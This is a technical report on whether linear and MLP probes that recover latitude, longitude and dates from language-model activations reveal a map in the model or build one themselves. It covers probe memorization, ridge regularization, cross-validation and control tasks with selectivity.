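# Does a probe find a map or make one? Memorization, control tasks and selectivity in probing language models for places and dates

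## What a coordinate probe is and what its score is used to claim

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a second, much smaller model, called the probe, to predict a known property of the inputs from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property. The method owes a good deal to neuroscience, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains: brain researchers train pattern classifiers on fMRI scans to decode what information a brain holds at a given moment. Each point of such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas in an artificial network researchers can read every number directly.

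A coordinate probe predicts a position, either the latitude and longitude of a place or the date of a person, work or event. The language models discussed here are trained on text and never on maps, so it is striking when a probe produces a recognisable map from their internal numbers. But the probe itself is trained on thousands of names paired with their correct coordinates, which amount to a map. The question throughout this report is how much of the resulting picture comes from the language model and how much from the probe.

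### From a name to a latitude

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses latitude 48.86 and longitude 2.35 as the coordinates of Paris. When a language model reads text containing the word "Paris", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens and partly by further computation on the vector itself. An activation is a token's vector after a given layer. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, each activation has 8,192.

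Most names are longer than one token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that 97% of the place and person names in its data ran to multiple tokens, with a median of three, using the tokenizer of Pythia, another family of open models. Researchers therefore take the activation at the last token, the only position in the name where information about the whole name can be present. For "St. Peter's Basilica", this is the last token of "Basilica", and the activation there can identify the building only if the layers have carried information about "St. Peter's" forward to it.

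A linear probe turns this activation into a latitude by a weighted sum:

predicted latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Here the a's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The probe learns separate weights for longitude. Training looks for weights that make the squared errors small over thousands of places, usually with a ridge penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The language model stays frozen. If the two sums for Paris come to 47.1 and 4.0, the probe has placed Paris in Burgundy, about 230 kilometres south-east of its true location.

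An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has a hidden layer between the activation and the prediction. Each unit in that layer computes its own weighted sum of the activation and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. This lets the probe fit bends and thresholds that a single weighted sum cannot. It is also a far bigger model, with over a million weights when there are 256 hidden units and the activation has 4,096 numbers.

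The prediction for Paris means little if Paris was in the probe's training data, because training adjusted the weights to get Paris right. So researchers set some entities aside, train on the rest, and score the probe only on these held-out entities. The usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the mean every time, and negative for anything worse than that (Modell, 2026, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*). An R² of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about a third of the typical spread of the data.

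R² measures error relative to the spread of the data, and places across the whole world are spread very widely. Barenholtz tested a probe on Llama-2-7B on about 6,000 held-out places and found a median error of 758 kilometres, farther than from Paris to Marseille, even though R² was roughly 0.9. For the year of death of historical figures, an R² of 0.78 corresponded to a median error of 95 years. A probe that was ten kilometres out everywhere would score almost 1 on a world dataset but would be useless within a single city. A high score on world places is therefore good evidence that the predictions land in the right part of the world, but much weaker evidence of anything finer.

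### The study that set the pattern

Most of the current argument goes back to Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted to "extract an actual map of the world". Earlier researchers had probed for geography, but with a few hundred well-known cities or with small models. Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets, three of places and three of dates, with 186,669 entities in total.

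The places in the world set are towns, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each had to have at least 5,000 page views over three years, to make it likely that a language model had seen it in training. The United States set adds counties, colleges and zip codes. The New York set comes from the city's own list of points of interest and includes many schools, churches and housing blocks that few people outside the neighbourhood could locate. The time sets cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

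About a quarter of the names in the world list came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state, but "Iowa" is still in the string. They also kept all the buildings of one New York complex together in either the training or the held-out set, and did the same with all the works of one artist or author. Otherwise a probe could place a university building because it had been trained on the location of the building next door.

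Gurnee and Tegmark followed the procedure described for Paris. They ran every name through the model, saved the last token's activation at every layer, and fitted a separate ridge probe for each layer. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. They hardly changed when a prompt asked for the place's latitude and longitude, which suggests that the information the probe uses is already present once the model has processed the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark.

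The table gives their held-out R² at 60% of the way through the layers, for the smallest and the largest Llama-2 model.

| Dataset | Entities | Linear, 7B | MLP, 7B | Linear, 70B | MLP, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
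| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores are clearly lowest for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the places being obscure, and took the 70B model's better score as a hint that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

The comparison between the two kinds of probe is more important to their argument. If latitude lay along a curved path through the activations, an MLP probe should be able to follow it and a linear probe should not. Across three model sizes and six datasets, the MLP probe never gains more than 0.02, and in half of the eighteen comparisons it does worse. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at the very least that a linear probe can decode them. The results support only the second,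 more careful wording. When the MLP probe does worse on held-out entities, as it does by almost 0.1 on the 7B headlines, it has probably fitted its training data too closely. The comparison therefore shows that extra flexibility did not help with this much data, but not what information the linear probe was using.

Researchers agree on the probe scores but disagree about what they mean. Barenholtz reran the Llama-2-7B probes and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death, compared with the original 0.88 and 0.79. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reran the New York probe and got 0.218, compared with the original 0.219.

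These results date from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. Later researchers have mostly changed the target as well as the model. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.2-3B for the relative positions of objects in short described scenes, such as a cup above a table. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports linear probes for distances between years in ten models, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) decodes calendar years in five languages. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the most recent models in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, training MLP probes for latitude and longitude on GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. When they clustered the activations of the untuned models and plotted the clusters on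 a map of Los Angeles, the clusters fell almost at random. The task was to describe the surroundings of rental listings, not to recognise famous names, so this result does not contradict the world scores, and it is consistent with the poor scores for New York.

### The claim, and three weaker readings of it

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude from these scores, and from further tests on single neurons and on whole countries left out of the training data, that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They argue against the view that a model learns only a huge collection of superficial statistics. They say explicitly that a map and a timeline are not yet a causal model of how the world works, and that they conjecture such a model but have not shown it. An earlier version of the abstract described a world model, rather than its basic ingredients, but called the evidence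 for it preliminary.

A high R² does not establish this much, because the probe may have memorized locations. A linear probe has thousands of weights for each coordinate, which Gurnee and Tegmark say is enough for "substantial memorization". Scoring on held-out entities rules out a probe that only stores a list of names and locations, because the list would not help with a new name. But a probe could still store the locations of its training entities and place a new one near whichever of them has a similar activation. Two names that share the word "Iowa" may have similar activations for that reason alone. If so, most of the geography is in the probe's weights, and the model supplies little more than a way to tell names apart.

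The activations may instead carry simpler facts, which the probe assembled into a map. In Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothetical example, the model has a separate direction in its activations for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Japan", but no information about where the countries lie. A linear probe can give the French direction a weight equal to the average latitude of France, and the Japanese direction a weight equal to that of Japan. Every place then lands in the middle of its country, and the plotted result looks like a map, even though the model supplied only country membership and the probe learned the countries' locations from the coordinates in its training data.

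Barenholtz scored a predictor that received only each place's true country and returned the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. It reached an R² of 0.96, higher than any probe in the table. Century predicts dates even better than country predicts coordinates. The information need not be an explicit category like these. Places in the same region are associated with similar words for languages, institutions and weather, and Barenholtz argues that such associations could support much of the decoding without a map. We would therefore expect a score of 0.9 on world places from a model with a map, but also from a model that is good at identifying countries.

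The remaining possibility is that the information is there but the model does not use it. A probe shows what somebody can extract from an activation. Gurnee and Tegmark, as well as Tehenan and colleagues, warn that decoding cannot settle whether later layers use the same information to produce the next word. For dates, there is some evidence that they do. Modell altered the activations of Llama-2-7B along a path his probe had found, and this shifted the years the model gave for the release of songs, films and books.

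More than one of these readings can be true at once, and some weaken the claim more than others. If the model does not use the information, it may still contain a map. If the probe assembled the map, the model has knowledge about places but no geometry. If the probe memorized the coordinates, its score is hardly evidence about the model.

They also lead to different predictions, so further checks can distinguish them in a way that a higher R² cannot. A probe that works by memorizing should be able to learn randomly assigned coordinates. A probe that relies on country membership should fail on a country missing from its training data, and should do about as well with any simpler input that identifies the country. If the model doesn't use the information, altering it inside the model should not change the output. The following checks test these predictions, beginning with how much a probe of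 this size can memorize.

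## Working out how much the probe can memorize, and setting the ridge penalty

A researcher can measure memorization on its own by giving every training place a random latitude and longitude, drawn independently of its activation. The activations carry no information about these coordinates, so whatever the probe gets right, it has stored in its own weights. For a linear probe, the amount is determined by d, the length of the activation and so the number of weights per coordinate, and n, the number of entities in the training set. The calculation doesn't require a language model, so it makes sense to do it first.

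### Fitting arbitrary coordinates

Subtracting the mean from the latitudes of the n training places gives a list y, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A linear probe usually can't produce every point in that space, because its predictions are a weighted sum of d lists, one for each component of the activation, containing that component's value at each place. The predictions therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace, and least-squares training finds the point in it nearest to y. The training R² is the share of y's squared length that lies in the subspace. If the latitudes are arbitrary, y points in a random direction, so this share is d/n on average.

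The same argument in matrix form will be useful later. Let A be the table of activations, with n rows and d columns. The predictions are Hy, where H = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Statisticians call H the hat matrix. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is d. For random latitudes with variance σ², the expected sum of squares that the probe explains is σ² times the trace, or σ²d, out of a total of σ²n.

Allowing for the constant b in the probe changes the expected R² very slightly. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives the exact value as (p − 1)/(n − 1), where p counts the constant as well. In the notation used here, this is d/(n − 1). The textbook also repeats a simulation that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. With 100 observations, p = 50 and no relation between predictors and outcome, R² centred on 0.5 over a thousand repetitions. Once d reaches n −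 1, the subspace contains every possible y, so the probe fits any labels perfectly. None of this depends on what the activations contain, and columns of pure noise would give the same results, provided that no component is a weighted sum of the others.

On held-out entities the memorized weights do harm. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof of a classical result for features with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution: errors in the weights add σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the expected squared error on a new case. The new place's arbitrary latitude has a variance of σ² that no probe can predict, so

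held-out R² = 1 − [σ² + σ²d/(n − d − 1)] / σ² = −d/(n − d − 1)

The table applies both formulas to 2,822 training cities and to 31,668 places, four-fifths of Gurnee and Tegmark's world set. Static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, regardless of context) typically have 300 numbers, while vectors from small language models typically have 768 or 1,024. The two largest vector lengths in the table are those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B.

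| Training entities (n) | Weights per coordinate (d) | Expected training R² | Expected held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,822 cities | 300 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| 2,822 cities | 768 | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| 2,822 cities | 1,024 | 0.36 | −0.57 |
| 2,822 cities | 4,096 | 1.00 | about −2.2 |
| 31,668 places | 4,096 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| 31,668 places | 8,192 | 0.26 | −0.35 |

With 2,822 cities and Llama-2-7B, the probe can reach a training R² of 1 on any labels, so that score is not evidence of anything. On the full world set, it can memorize only about an eighth of the variance.

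The held-out column matters more for the published results. Memorizing arbitrary coordinates always lowers the expected held-out score, so it can't explain an R² of 0.88 on places the probe never saw. The drop is also small when the signal is strong, because the probe can only overfit the variance that the signal leaves unexplained. If a linear probe with unlimited data would reach an R² of ρ, the same formula gives an expected held-out score of 1 − (1 − ρ)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1). For ρ = 0.9, this is 0.885 with 31,668 places and 4,096 weights, and 0.84 with 2,822 cities and 1,024 weights.

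Leaving out the penalty lowers the score far more when the signal is weak. An unpenalized probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights. Trained on four-fifths of the New York set, about 15,870 places, it would score about −0.03 even if it could reach 0.5 with unlimited data. Gurnee and Tegmark's ridge probe scored 0.36, so the probe needs the penalty to get any result for New York.

The held-out figures are close to a best case. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) proves that Gaussian features are almost the easiest kind for this problem, and Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations with heavy-tailed features that the Gaussian formulas understate the error in small samples. Language model activations are not Gaussian, so the formulas are worth checking on real activations. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) describes a way to do this by repeatedly shuffling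 the targets among the cases, refitting the model, and recording R². For coordinates, each latitude should stay with its longitude.

With 31,668 places and 4,096 weights, the training R² after shuffling should be about 0.129 and vary by only about 0.003 between shuffles. A clearly lower value means that a penalty is still on, or that the activations have fewer independent directions than components. If the researcher assigns the random coordinates by name and the held-out R² is clearly positive, the same names are in both the training and held-out sets.

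### Why held-out error peaks when d is near n

Under the formula, expected held-out R² falls without limit as the number of weights, d, approaches the number of cities, n. With 2,822 cities and arbitrary coordinates, it is −2.4 for 2,000 weights, −22 for 2,700 and −133 for 2,800.

When the probe has nearly as many weights as there are cities, it can fit almost every city exactly, but only by using every direction in the activations, including some along which the training cities hardly differ. Turning those tiny differences into large changes in latitude takes enormous weights. A held-out city usually differs somewhat more along these directions than the training cities do, so the enormous weights put its prediction thousands of kilometres off.

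The problem eases once the probe has more than n weights. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and standard software returns the one with the smallest weights. With more directions to choose from, those weights can be smaller. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that, for features with equal variance, the error that noise adds rises with the ratio d/n up to 1 and then falls as 1/(d/n − 1). This accounts for the −2.2 in the table. With 3,000 weights the score would be about −16, and with 8,192 about −0.5.

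This peak can distort comparisons between language models on a fixed list of cities. An unpenalized probe may do terribly on a model with 2,700 numbers per activation and much better on a larger model, simply because the larger model is further from the peak. On a plot, this would look like geographic knowledge improving with scale. A ridge penalty removes most of the peak because it stops the probe from putting enormous weights on weak directions.

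### Counting the weights of an MLP probe

An MLP probe has no formula as simple as d/n, but its weights are easy to count. The one that Gurnee and Tegmark used on Llama-2-70B has 256 hidden units, each with 8,192 weights and a constant, for 2,097,408 parameters. The output layer adds 514 for the two coordinates. The total is about 2.1 million, or 66 for every training place in the world set, which is enough to fit arbitrary coordinates. How closely the probe fits them in practice depends on how long it trains and how it is regularized. Chu and colleagues chose an MLP probe because it can recover location information that a linear probe would miss, and trained it for ten passes over the data. Such short training limits memorization, but measuring how much requires training the same probe on shuffled coordinates.

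*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an idea of how often a flexible probe memorizes. The study is about function vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to make it perform a task such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. In a side experiment, Nadaf trained 1,272 MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units to predict the answers from the activations of six models. Of these, 591 fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking the right answer in the top ten at least 95% of the time. On unseen inputs, 165 of the 591 ranked it in the top ten at least half the time, while the other 426 (72%) did so less than a tenth of the time.

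That rate doesn't carry over to the world set, because Nadaf's tasks were tiny. The largest had 95 input words, 76 of them for training, each in eight sentence templates. That gave 608 training activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers each, so even a linear probe could have fitted them perfectly without a penalty. But a near-perfect fit to the training data was a sign of memorization more often than not, and that does carry over. Nadaf could see this only because he split the data by input word rather than by row. Otherwise a probe could have trained on "hot" in seven templates and been tested on it in the eighth.

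### What the ridge penalty does

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The constant b is exempt from the penalty. If A and y have their means subtracted, there is an exact solution:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, until the probe predicts the mean for every place. When d is larger than n, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but any λ above zero gives one. Researchers can also constrain a probe with dropout or a limit on its rank, and Hewitt and Liang compared such constraints when they introduced control tasks in 2019.

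The penalty is easiest to understand one direction at a time. It is always possible to rotate the axes of the activation space so that positions along different axes are uncorrelated across the training entities. (Principal component analysis does the same thing.) Let s² be the sum of the squared positions of all training entities along one such direction. It is large if the entities differ a lot along that direction and small if they hardly differ. An unpenalized probe fits whatever part of y lines up with the direction. A ridge probe keeps only a fraction of that fit:

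s² / (s² + λ)

A direction keeps 99% of its fit when s² is 100λ, half when s² equals λ, and 1% when s² is λ/100. The penalty nearly removes the fit along weak directions, the ones that cause the peak near d = n.

The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions over all directions. They equal d when λ is zero and fall towards zero as λ grows. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) shows that the constant adds 1 to this sum for any set of features and any λ.

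It is tempting to put this number in place of d and expect a training R² of (effective degrees of freedom)/n on arbitrary coordinates, but that is too low. The predictions are still Hy, now with H = A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ, and the errors are (I − H)y. For random latitudes with variance σ² the expected sum of squared errors is σ²(n − 2 tr H + tr H²), where tr is the trace. Therefore

expected training R² = (2 tr H − tr H²) / n

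The trace of H is the effective degrees of freedom, and the trace of H² is the sum of the squared fractions. Without a penalty, H² equals H and the formula reduces to d/n. With a penalty, tr H² is smaller than tr H, so the result is always above tr H/n. For example, a direction that keeps half its fit adds 0.5 to the effective degrees of freedom but 0.75 to the numerator, because half a fit removes three-quarters of the squared error along that direction. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) lists the numerator as one of three definitions of degrees of freedom used for ridge regression, and it is the largest of the three.

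### A case small enough to work by hand

Four places and two activation components are enough to see all of this. The latitudes in the table are arbitrary and average zero.

| Place | a₁ | a₂ | Arbitrary latitude | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 3 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −10 | −20 | −13 |

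The components are uncorrelated, so no rotation is needed. The squares of a₁ add up to 16 and those of a₂ to 4. Multiplying each component by the latitudes and adding up gives 80 for a₁ and 40 for a₂. The unpenalized weights are therefore 80/16 = 5 and 40/4 = 10. With λ = 4 they are 80/20 = 4 and 40/8 = 5. The penalty shrinks the first weight to 16/20 = 0.8 of its unpenalized size and the second to 4/8 = 0.5, so the probe has 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 effective degrees of freedom instead of 2.

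The squared latitudes add up to 1,200. The unpenalized probe misses every place by 10 degrees, for a total squared error of 400 and a training R² of 0.67. The ridge probe's total squared error is 516, and its R² is 0.57. The formula gives the same R², since tr H is 1.3, tr H² is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, and (2.6 − 0.89)/3 = 0.57. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because fitting the constant uses up one of the four degrees of freedom, which makes no practical difference with thousands of places. The match is exact because these latitudes have equal squared length in every direction. With other random latitudes, the R² would scatter around 0.57. The penalty cuts the effective degrees of freedom by 35% but the fit to meaningless labels by only 15%.

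### Choosing λ

The usual way to choose λ is leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one training entity, fits the probe to the rest, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every entity. The best λ has the smallest total squared error on the missing entities. Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs this way, within the training set. Training error can't be used to choose λ because it is always lowest at λ = 0.

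It sounds like 31,668 separate fits for each value of λ, but ridge regression needs only one. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) derives the shortcut, and *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) gives the form that allows for the constant:

error when entity i is missing = (ordinary error for i) / (1 − hᵢ − 1/n)

Here hᵢ, the leverage of entity i, is the i-th diagonal entry of H. It measures how strongly the probe's prediction for entity i depends on that entity's own label. A common variant, generalized cross-validation, replaces each leverage with the average leverage.

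The four places show that cross-validation works. When A is left out, the other three places all have latitude −10, so the unpenalized probe fits them perfectly, predicts −10 for A, and is 40 degrees out. It is also 40 degrees out for each of the others when that place is left out, which makes the total squared error 6,400. The error falls to 2,857 at λ = 4, to 2,287 at λ = 16, and to 2,133 when λ is so large that the probe ignores the activations. Cross-validation therefore selects the largest λ tested, which is correct because the latitudes are arbitrary.

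In a real study this can go wrong in several ways, and most of them leave a visible trace.

The held-out entities must play no part in choosing λ or the layer. With 29 values of λ and 32 layers there are 928 combinations, and the best held-out score among them is partly luck. This shows up as a lower score on a third set of entities that played no part in the choice. Barenholtz avoided this problem by choosing the layer on a validation portion of the training data, and only then scoring the held-out places.

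Near-duplicate names distort cross-validation the most. Suppose each of the four places appears twice, under slightly different names but with the same activation and the same arbitrary latitude. Removing one copy of A now leaves the other in the training data, so a probe that has memorized its latitude can partly predict the removed copy's. The leave-one-out error is 2,048 without a penalty, about 1,930 at λ = 3, and 3,135 for a probe that ignores the activations. Cross-validation now selects a light penalty and gives an R² of about 0.2, even though the latitudes are arbitrary.

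Keeping related names on the same side of the main split, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, doesn't prevent this. When a New York complex is in the training set, leave-one-out removes one building at a time and keeps its neighbours. If this affected their results, it would have made λ too small, which would have lowered their held-out scores. The sign of the problem is a cross-validated R² well above the held-out R². The remedy is to remove whole groups at a time, such as all the buildings of a complex, all the works of an author or all the spellings of a name. This is K-fold cross-validation with the groups kept whole, and *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* gives a fast way to compute K-fold errors for ridge regression.

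The effect of the ridge penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If a component's values are ten times larger, a weight a tenth of the size contributes the same amount to the prediction and adds a hundredth of the penalty. Without rescaling, components with large values are barely penalized and those with small values can hardly contribute. Multiplying all the activations by ten and refitting with the same λ shows whether scale affects the score. If it does, the same λ regularizes by different amounts in layers or models whose activations differ in scale.

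The usual remedy is to standardize each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed only on the training entities. This can do harm when a component is almost constant, because it makes that component, including any noise in it, as large as the rest. *Linear Model and Extensions* treats scaling as a convention that a researcher may have reasons to drop, but its ridge results do require subtracting the means from the features and the outcome.

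Standardizing also helps in estimating how large the λ values in the grid need to be. With standardized components, the average s² is n, as long as d is no larger than n. For 31,668 places, a λ of 1,000 is a very weak penalty, because an average direction keeps 97% of its fit. Barenholtz used 20 values from 0.01 to 1,000 for smaller problems, but 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000 for the world places and historical figures. At 100,000, an average direction keeps 24%. If all 4,096 directions were equally strong, that would leave 985 effective degrees of freedom and reduce the expected training R² on arbitrary coordinates from 0.13 to 0.05. The directions in real activations vary greatly in strength, so a researcher should compute these figures from the actual values of s².

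If the chosen λ is at one end of the grid, the grid may be too narrow. When λ is at the upper end, either the grid stops too early or, as with the four places, the activations don't help the probe predict the target. Extending the grid shows which explanation is right. If the grid stopped too early, the error reaches a minimum and rises again. If the activations don't help, the error levels off at the error of guessing the mean. A λ at the lower end is less worrying when n is many times d, but the grid should still extend far enough to show that the error has stopped changing.

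A few unusual entities can determine the choice of λ. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) points out that choosing λ by leave-one-out minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors. The weights come from the shortcut formula, which divides each entity's error by one minus its leverage, so a leverage of 0.9 multiplies the error by ten. In a list of place names, such an entity might be a garbled entry or one in an unexpected script. Removing the few entities with the highest leverage and choosing λ again will show whether the choice depended on them.

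After choosing λ, the researcher refits the probe on the whole training set and evaluates it once on the held-out entities. Reporting λ, the effective degrees of freedom and the training R² alongside the held-out R² lets readers work out how much of the training fit could be due to chance. Whether to keep the same λ for arbitrary labels is a separate decision, which is part of designing a control task.

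### What the penalty leaves alone

Overfitting is a minor worry for the world map. Barenholtz reduced each Llama-2-7B activation to its 300 strongest principal components and refitted the probe. With about 31,000 training places, this lowers the share of arbitrary coordinates that an unpenalized probe can memorize from 0.13 to 0.01. Held-out R² fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test for the same reason, and found that as they added components, R² improved more slowly than the accuracy of the predictions' rank order. They concluded that the model represents space and time in its strongest components, and that the probe needs extra weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

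But a penalty, or a cut in the number of components, only limits how well the probe can fit chance patterns. The probe can still learn a pattern that holds across the data, and that pattern need not be a map. In the hypothetical model that represents only country membership, if 500 training places are in France and each has a value of 1 along the French direction, then s² is roughly 500. With λ = 50, the direction keeps 91% of its fit. A country with five training places keeps 9%, so the probe predicts locations near the world average for its places. The penalty would barely affect countries with many training places, and the probe would still be supplying the layout of the world from its own training data.

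Real country directions may be strong enough to survive in this way, since Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places.

Barenholtz also fitted ridge probes to static word vectors, averaged over the words of each name. These have only 300 numbers, so the probes could memorize at most about 1% of the variance of arbitrary coordinates. They still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on held-out places, because places in the same region have names that occur with similar words. That regularity holds for both training and held-out places, so cross-validation does not favor a λ that removes it. A much larger λ would lower the scores on both the word vectors and the language model's activations, but it would not show whether either score came from a map.

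## Running a control task and computing selectivity

Memorizing lowers a coordinate probe's held-out score, because every held-out place is new to the probe. In much of the probing literature, memorizing raises the score. When a probe predicts parts of speech, for example, the same words occur in the training and test text, so a probe that has stored "the" as a determiner will label every later "the" correctly, whatever the language model has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can score by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang train the probe a second time on a control task, a copy of the real task with random labels, which the probe can learn only by memorizing. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

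*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same work, explains the danger with an example in an invented language, which might be adapted to English as follows. Suppose a model's activations separate nouns from all other words but don't distinguish verbs from adjectives. A probe should then confuse verbs with adjectives, and we could learn something about the model from its errors. But the activations probably also identify the individual word. Given enough labelled examples, the probe learns that "eat" is a verb and "green" an adjective, and the errors disappear. The post compares this to using a neural network to label photographs, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognize objects.

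### Giving every word a random label

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that a word has the same label every time it occurs, regardless of context. Randomness means that the researcher draws each word's label independently of the others. A language model can't have learned these labels in training, because they didn't exist yet. A probe can still learn them if it can identify the word from its activation and has enough capacity to store the word's label.

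Hewitt and Liang's main experiment used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with tags that were common in the real data more likely to be drawn. If "run" was assigned the preposition tag, it kept that tag everywhere. They replaced the real tags with these in both the training and the test sentences, and trained the same kind of probe on the same activations. A control task therefore requires training a second probe, but not running the language model again.

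A control task differs from ordinary label shuffling because it gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag. If each occurrence of "run" had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help on the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance. A control task measures how well a probe does on new sentences when it can use only the word's identity.

A control task can use labels other than tags. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find each word's parent in the grammatical analysis of the sentence. In "the black cat slept", for example, the parent of "black" is "cat". The possible answers depend on the length of the sentence, so a fixed answer for each word wouldn't make sense. Instead, they gave each word one of three rules, which always picked the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last.

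The random labels in a control task should follow whatever shortcut the researcher suspects, which need not involve words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, to predict whether patching an activation into the model would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 probes beat this second control.

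There is a ceiling on control accuracy. The probe can be right about any test word that occurred in training, but has to guess the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the label a word had in training and the most common label for any new word. Its accuracy is

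1 − (share of test occurrences whose word is new) × (share of labels other than the most common one)

If 3% of the test occurrences are new words and the most common tag covers 14% of the labels, the ceiling is 1 − 0.03 × 0.86, or 97.4%.

When no test word occurred in training, the ceiling drops to chance and the control score doesn't measure memorization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, gives this as a reason for not running a control task. With R², subtracting the control score can even inflate selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control R² was negative on tasks about short word sequences because no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets, so selectivity was higher than the real score. A list of places has the same problem if each name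 occurs only once, and a control task for coordinates has to avoid it.

### The part-of-speech experiment

Hewitt and Liang used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo builds one vector per word from the word's letters alone, then passes these vectors through two layers that use context. The probes were trained on activations from the first of these two layers, using 39,832 sentences, and the MLP probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the parent-finding task, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores each possible parent by a weighted sum of products between the word's activations and the possible parent's.

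The table gives accuracies in percent with these default settings. The second-to-last column shows selectivity after adding dropout, which switches off a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. The last column shows selectivity after adding a limit that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for its selectivity.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | With dropout | With chosen limit |
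|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Parent, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
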